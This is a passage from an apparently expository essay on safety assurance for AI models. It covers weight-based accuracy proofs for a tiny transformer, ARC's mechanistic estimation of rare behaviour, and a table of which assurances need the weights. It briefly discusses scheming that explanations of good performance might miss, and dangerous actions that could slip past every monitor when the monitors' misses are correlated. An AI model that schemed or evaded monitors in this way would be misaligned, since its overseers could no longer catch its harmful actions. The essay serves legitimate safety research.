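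The researchers worked out from the weights how the models did it. The attention head attends more to larger numbers, about 3.4 times more for each step up, and copies the numbers it attends to into the output, so the model usually outputs the largest number.

Each proof consists of a program that calculates a lower bound on the model's accuracy from its weights, and a mathematical argument that the bound holds whatever the weights are. A mistaken explanation can therefore make the guarantee weaker but not false. Tests that swap activations lack this protection, since a false description can pass them if the map between the network and the algorithm is flexible enough.

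The researchers compared 102 ways of constructing a proof, which fall into three broad kinds. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations its program needed.

| Kind of proof | What it uses about the model | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | nothing | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | the separate paths through the model | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
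| Sub-cubic (a good example) | the whole explanation | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences. The cubic proof relies on the fact that if a transformer of this simple design is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that mix those numbers. The program only has to check the simpler sequences, which number on the order of 64³ rather than 64⁴.

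The sub-cubic proofs need even fewer checks. They use the finding that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size. The program can therefore consider all the much smaller numbers together and assume the worst case among them.

The program has to assume the worst case for every part of the model that the explanation doesn't cover. Suppose the right answer leads its nearest rival by 5 points, and each unexplained part could change that lead by 1 point in either direction. With three unexplained parts, the program can still guarantee a lead of 2 points, but with six it can't guarantee any lead. If the six changes were independent, they would partly cancel out and typically add up to only about 2.4 points, but the guarantee has to hold even if all six reduce the lead.

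Gross and colleagues had this problem even though their explanation was nearly exact. The main pattern in the attention scores was about 620 times as strong as the next one. But the model computes those scores by multiplying several matrices together. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst way, the total error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that larger networks often have no short, understandable reason why small errors don't build up.

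The strength of a guarantee also shows how faithful the explanation is. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees tended to be stronger for models that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to test how accurate and simple any mechanistic explanation is.

These proofs use two levels of description. The program has to read the weights, because the guarantee concerns one particular network. The intermediate description, an account of attention and copying, makes the proof short.

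The weights also show that the copying step clearly favours the right number only when that number is above about 7. The short account, "attend to the largest number and copy it", may therefore be wrong when all four numbers are smaller, which happens in roughly one sequence in 8,000. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that a short description can miss such a case, but in this model the researchers could find it by looking one level down.

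The method is far from a guarantee against one-in-a-billion failures. A model with a minimum accuracy of 95.3% could still be wrong on nearly one input in twenty, and the task is far simpler than those people give language models.

### Estimating rare behaviour from the weights

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might do better by estimating what unexplained errors typically do instead of assuming the worst. ARC, which funded their project, is trying to develop such estimates. It calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it is derived from the network's structure without assuming that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. If a model gives the same answer to 100 inputs, researchers using a mechanistic method can't conclude that the model usually gives that answer unless something in its structure explains why.

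Network A, which adds max(0, x) and max(0, −x), is simple enough to analyse exactly. Suppose the inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each of the two terms then averages 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so the network's average output is about 0.8. Its output is above 6 only if x is above 6 or below −6, which happens about 2 times in a billion. Random testing would take about 500 million runs, on average, to produce one example.

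Someone who knew only that the network computes the absolute value could do the same calculation. An exact higher-level description can therefore be enough, even for very rare events. We know from the weights that this one is exact.

For larger networks, ARC uses an approximation called cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a set of varying quantities, in this case the network's activations. The first ones are averages, the next describe how much the activations vary and how pairs of them vary together, and later ones describe departures from a bell curve. The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs and uses the weights to estimate those of each layer in turn, up to the output. It uses every weight but keeps only a summary of the activations.

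Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tested the method on networks with random weights. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, it sometimes matched the accuracy of random sampling using less than a hundredth of the computation.

Wu and colleagues estimated how often a value in the network would exceed a threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. For events rarer than about 1 in 5,695, that much sampling does worse than guessing that they never happen. Their method had a typical error of less than 30% for events 100 times rarer, or about 1 in 570,000.

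The method has three important limits:

- **Depth.** With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. ARC has since organised a public contest to find better methods, and the contest page on AIcrowd acknowledges that the existing ones break down in deeper networks.
- **Training.** The method assumes random weights. Training can make complicated relationships between activations important, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proposes giving the algorithm "advice" about which ones to track. Nobody yet knows how to produce that advice for a large model.
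- **Inputs.** The experiments used inputs from a bell curve, which is much easier to describe than the messages people send to a chatbot.

ARC had some earlier success with trained models. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes methods that used a model's internals and beat simple random sampling. In 2025, ARC also reported substantial progress on networks with two layers of weights, where only the second layer was trained.

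ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models released in January 2026, shows how hard trained networks are to understand. Some of the models are trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC deduced from the weights of one, which has 10 parameters and takes a list of two numbers, that it should fail about once in 13,000 tries, very close to the measured rate. But the largest model ARC believed it more or less fully understood had only 32 parameters.

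The next model ARC's researchers studied closely had 432 parameters, and they could not fully explain it. They identified several neurons that track the largest number so far, or the largest apart from one particular entry. Using this idea, they built a network by hand that was right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. But they couldn't use the idea to calculate the trained model's accuracy.

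Working only at the lowest level doesn't solve this problem. For the 10-parameter model, the researchers divided the possible inputs into regions where the network follows a linear formula, then checked each region. The number of regions grows exponentially in deeper networks. ARC expects that explaining the 432-parameter model will require features as well as calculations of this kind.

The weights may not contain the explanation in a usable form. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody with a realistic amount of computing power could learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. In a 2026 overview, a researcher at ARC warns that standard analysis would be hopeless, in the worst case, for a network whose weights were scrambled like this. ARC therefore wants to record each new structure as it forms during training. If that is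 necessary, the strongest assurances will require a record of training as well as the weights.

An explanation also has to cover the right behaviour. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that a method for finding the causes of a model's good performance may not explain scheming, because scheming is irrelevant to performance on the training data. Researchers would need a way to make sure the explanation covers scheming too.

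### Whether partial methods could be enough

Engineers in other fields often make very safe systems without describing them at the lowest level, such as individual atoms. Aviation regulators generally expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can run a test that long, so engineers measure how often individual parts such as pumps and sensors fail, provide backups for the important ones, and calculate how often everything would fail together.

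This is good evidence that an intermediate description can support claims about one-in-a-billion events. But the calculation depends on knowing whether the parts fail independently, as in ARC's example of the three conditions. Aircraft designers keep backup systems separate and look for shared causes of failure, such as a single power supply, whereas ordinary training doesn't separate a network's parts.

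People who would stop at a higher level can also combine several imperfect safeguards. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of a model's dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, only 1 dangerous action in 1,000 will get past all three. But if 5% of dangerous actions fool every monitor, at least 50 in 1,000 will get through, no matter how many more monitors of the same kind are added.

*Returning to ARC*, a 2026 essay by ARC's executive director, raises a similar worry about current safety methods. Many depend on people being able to recognise malicious behaviour when someone points it out, so they could all stop working at about the same time. The essay estimates a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and only about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals in time.

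Those figures are one person's guesses, but they don't support relying on a single approach. If existing methods can probably be made to work, most effort should go into applying them well, and the essay accepts that poor implementation is a serious danger. Some research should still go closer to the weights in case those methods fail.

### Which assurances need the weights

Some assurances don't require looking inside the model at all, and others require the weights only to check a higher-level description.

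| Assurance | What it takes | Whether it needs the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The model usually does well on familiar requests | ordinary testing | no |
| It fails less than once in a million requests like those tested | about 3 million clean trials and a reliable judge | no |
| It can't carry out a particular action, such as sending a payment | separate software that blocks the action | no |
| It uses one procedure and not another for a certain task | features or circuits, tested by intervention | sometimes, as a check |
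| Its failures are too rare to find by sampling | a very accurate description, including how the causes of failure are related | usually, to confirm the description |
| It never fails on any input in a large set | a proof about that particular network | yes, unless someone can test every input |
| It contains no harmful hidden mechanism | an account of the whole network | yes, and perhaps a record of its training |

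Blocking an action is often the easiest way to get a strong guarantee, because the block holds whatever leads the model to attempt the action. It doesn't help when the harm comes from the model's text, as when someone follows subtly bad advice.

Even a proof that accounted for every weight would depend on facts that the weights don't contain. Gross and colleagues could define a right answer exactly because their model's task was to find the largest of four numbers. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a catastrophe. To calculate how often one will happen, researchers would also need to know what people will ask the model.
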